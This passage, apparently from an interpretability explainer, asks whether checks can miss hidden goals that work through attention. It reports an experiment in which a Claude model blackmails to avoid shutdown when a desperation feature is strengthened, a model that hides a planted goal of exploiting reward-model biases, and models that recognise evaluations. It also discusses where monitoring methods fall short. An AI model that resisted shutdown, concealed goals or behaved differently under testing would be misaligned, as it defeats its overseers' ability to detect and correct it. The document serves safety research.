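Attribution graphs can therefore now include selection rules, but in much of current practice they still don't. QK attributions have worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but most of the open methods have been limited to models between 67 million and 8 billion parameters. Even when researchers trace attention, they can end up at error nodes, as happened in the quiz. A goal that influenced which answers the model marked as correct could lie beyond the point where that trace ended.

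### Other ways to find a selection rule

The simplest check is to change the prompt. In the cosine example, Haiku worked backwards from an answer the user suggested. When Lindsey and colleagues varied the suggestion, the model's reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user had proposed. When the problem was the square root of 64, which the model could calculate, it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. This comparison shows that the suggestion determined the model's answer in the cosine example, and it does so without explaining attention.

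Testers could find influential passages by removing them one at a time. For a prompt with 100 passages, this takes 100 extra runs. But if two passages contain the same information, removing either one alone may change nothing, and testing every pair would take 4,950 runs. Removing a passage also can show only that it mattered. To learn why, testers have to guess at possible reasons and write prompts that distinguish between them.

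A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. According to the Anthropic card, the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 5, when asked to, could distinguish the institute's evaluations from matched deployment data with 95% accuracy. If a selection rule depended on signs that the model was being tested, experiments with altered prompts could give reassuring results that didn't hold outside tests.

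Researchers can also intervene inside the model. If they suppress a feature and let attention change freely, the test includes any effect the feature has through queries and keys. But it is hard to know which feature to try. In a May 2026 update, researchers at Anthropic tested several similar-looking features related to desperation in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Strengthening one of the features led the model to blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect.

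That feature's connections to later features had suggested that it would be the one to matter. In a broader test, showing an AI model such connections modestly helped it pick out influential features. The connections are calculated from virtual weights, which don't include influence on attention patterns, so choosing candidates this way could miss a feature that works mainly by directing attention.

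Probes require fewer resources, and they could read a head's queries or keys just as well as the residual stream. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really boring technique" that works. But someone has to first choose the concept and collect examples of it, and a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects.

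Natural language autoencoders, the method behind the descriptions of Opus 5's activations, don't require researchers to choose a concept first. One language model turns an activation into a short text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

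They also gave the method to AI agents that had to find out what was wrong with the model trained to please reward models. With these descriptions, agents could discover that the model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models, even without seeing its training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The choice of layer mattered, because descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

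In the test with odd and even numbers, the descriptions showed that the model represented even numbers as earning a reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers would be penalised, and converted both versions back into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's activations at one token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd answers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change of the same kind.

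This is fairly good evidence that the represented reward influenced which instruction the model followed, but it doesn't show how. If the change to the residual stream at that token is $\delta$, the key there changes by $W_K\delta$ and the value by $W_V\delta$. Later heads might have attended less to the token, or attended just as much and copied something different.

The descriptions often include invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust recurring themes more than individual claims. They cover what an activation contains, not the computation that uses it, so they would not directly show a pairing in a head's weights. Each activation also takes around 500 tokens of text to describe, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The choice of context matters most in long transcripts.

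Several checks could reveal a goal acting through attention, and some of them don't require understanding attention. A more defensible version of the premise is that all of these checks could miss a rule that applies only in unusual situations. Altered prompts and interventions can reveal such a rule only if someone tests the right situation, and the readouts can reveal it only if someone looks at the right tokens and layer.

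### Unexplained is not the same as concealed

Attention is unexplained when researchers' methods don't trace its causes. This applies equally to a head that links "she" to "Maria" and to one that might serve a hidden goal. Concealment also requires something in the model's training or behaviour that makes a goal harder to find. Attention can be unexplained without this, so an attribution graph with frozen attention is not evidence of concealment.

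The model trained to please reward models concealed its goal in conversation, but its features were still readable. Concealing a goal in conversation therefore doesn't automatically hide it inside the model. However, nothing in this model's training penalised readable features, so the case is weak evidence about a model under pressure to hide its internal states as well.

A check generally provides weaker evidence if training has rewarded the model for passing it. A reader of one of Nanda's posts made this point about the polite answers of commercial chatbots. Because companies work hard to shape those answers, the reader thought a model's internals might be more reliable evidence. This advantage would shrink if developers also trained models to pass internal checks.

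The researchers who traced selection rules in Haiku, Llama and other models didn't report signs that any of those rules served to avoid detection. For now, the evidence gives reason to worry about what the methods miss, but it doesn't support the claim that models are hiding goals there.

### How much explanation is enough

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues that without major breakthroughs, neither interpretability nor behavioural tests will provide highly reliable safeguards against a superintelligent system. By "highly reliable" he means roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He thinks people who distrust a model's outputs often fail to hold interpretability to the same standard, and says he used to do this too.

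One of his reasons is that it is hard to prove a negative. Researchers who find no deceptive mechanism can't easily know whether they missed one, or whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure. A reader replied that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run just that part and leave out the rest. Another reader agreed in principle but thought the best existing explanations covered only about 20–50% of the small parts of models they were meant to explain.

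Running only the understood part of attention would mean computing the scores from labelled feature pairs and dropping the other terms. If features accounted for 99% of a query and 99% of a key, they would account for about 98% of the score. With a score of 10, the missing 0.2 would change the ratio between two positions' attention weights by about 22%. Whether that mattered would depend on the prompt, and the errors could grow over many layers. A further reply is that even a good reconstruction can contain more than its labels describe, for example in the exact strengths of the features.

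The more hopeful view is that partial explanations are already useful and can improve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that if developers could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. The audits with natural-language descriptions give this view some support, since they uncovered a planted goal without access to the training data that created it. They don't show that the same approach would find a goal nobody had planted.

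Part of the disagreement comes from asking different things of an explanation. A partial explanation can be enough to establish that a model has a goal, as with the bias features. It is much weaker evidence that a model has none. Suppose that 10% of some group of models have a hidden goal, and that a check detects it in 30% of those models without ever raising a false alarm. The probability that a model has a hidden goal after passing the check is

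$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9} = 7.2\%$$

Adding checks helps mainly if they tend to miss different goals. If a model passes three independent checks of this quality, the probability falls to 3.7%. But if all three miss the same goals, for example because none of them can detect what attention does, it stays at 7.2%.

Nanda also argues for using interpretability as one of several sources of evidence whose errors are not closely related. His view has since become more settled. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he explained that his team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to work that it can test on concrete safety problems. In his introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview, Robert Wiblin wrote that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". Yet in the same interview Nanda said that if developers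 get the early stages right, they can be "pretty confident" that a system isn't sabotaging them.

Both sides could accept that attention needs explaining when a conclusion depends on it. For example, an auditor who concludes that a false report was innocent because the model "attended to" a different number needs to know why it did. The auditor doesn't need that kind of explanation to find out whether a model will follow instructions hidden in emails, because they can test that directly.

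### A test with a known rule

The argument would be easier to judge if researchers could try their methods on a model whose selection rule they already knew. One way to do this would be to take an open model and write prompts that each contain a request, a scoring note and some unrelated passages. The experiment could then go as follows:

1. Train copies of the model to follow four different rules: use the latest passage, use the scoring note if the prompt mentions grading, always favour the scoring note, or use the note only if it applies to the current answer. Change only the query and key weights, so that the new behaviour has to start in attention.
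2. Train other copies to follow the same rules by changing only the MLP weights, and leave some copies without any added rule.
3. Give the copies to teams that don't know which is which, and let each team use one method.
4. Ask the teams to name the rule, say which part of the model implements it, and predict the model's behaviour on prompts where the four rules give different results.

The teams shouldn't have the original model, because comparing the weights would show them which heads had changed. The copies without an added rule would show how often a method finds a rule that isn't there. With 16 copies that each follow one of the four rules, a team that guessed would get about four right, and would get ten or more right only about 0.2% of the time.

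Training might fail for the last of the four rules if the original model didn't already represent whether a note applies. That failure would suggest that query and key weights can't implement goal-relevant selection on their own.

If the argument is right, graphs with frozen attention should do well on rules in the MLPs and poorly on rules in the query and key weights. Methods that explain attention should narrow the gap. If the teams identified every rule by altering prompts alone, that would clearly refute the claim that no other check would work, at least for rules that apply in ordinary situations. A harder version of the test could make the rule depend on a rare subject that the teams don't know about.

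Existing studies each supply part of this experiment. Lee and colleagues trained small attention heads to match known properties and checked whether their method recovered those properties, but the heads had no goal. The developers of the Haiku model with the hidden goal know which goal they trained into it, but not how it selects context, so an explanation of its attention can't be checked against a known answer.

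Anthropic has also made a version of that model from Llama, an open model. Simple tests of its behaviour failed to uncover the goal, although a feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited reward-model biases. Researchers could add a known selection rule to this model's query and key weights and see which methods find the rule, which find the goal, and whether any connects the two.
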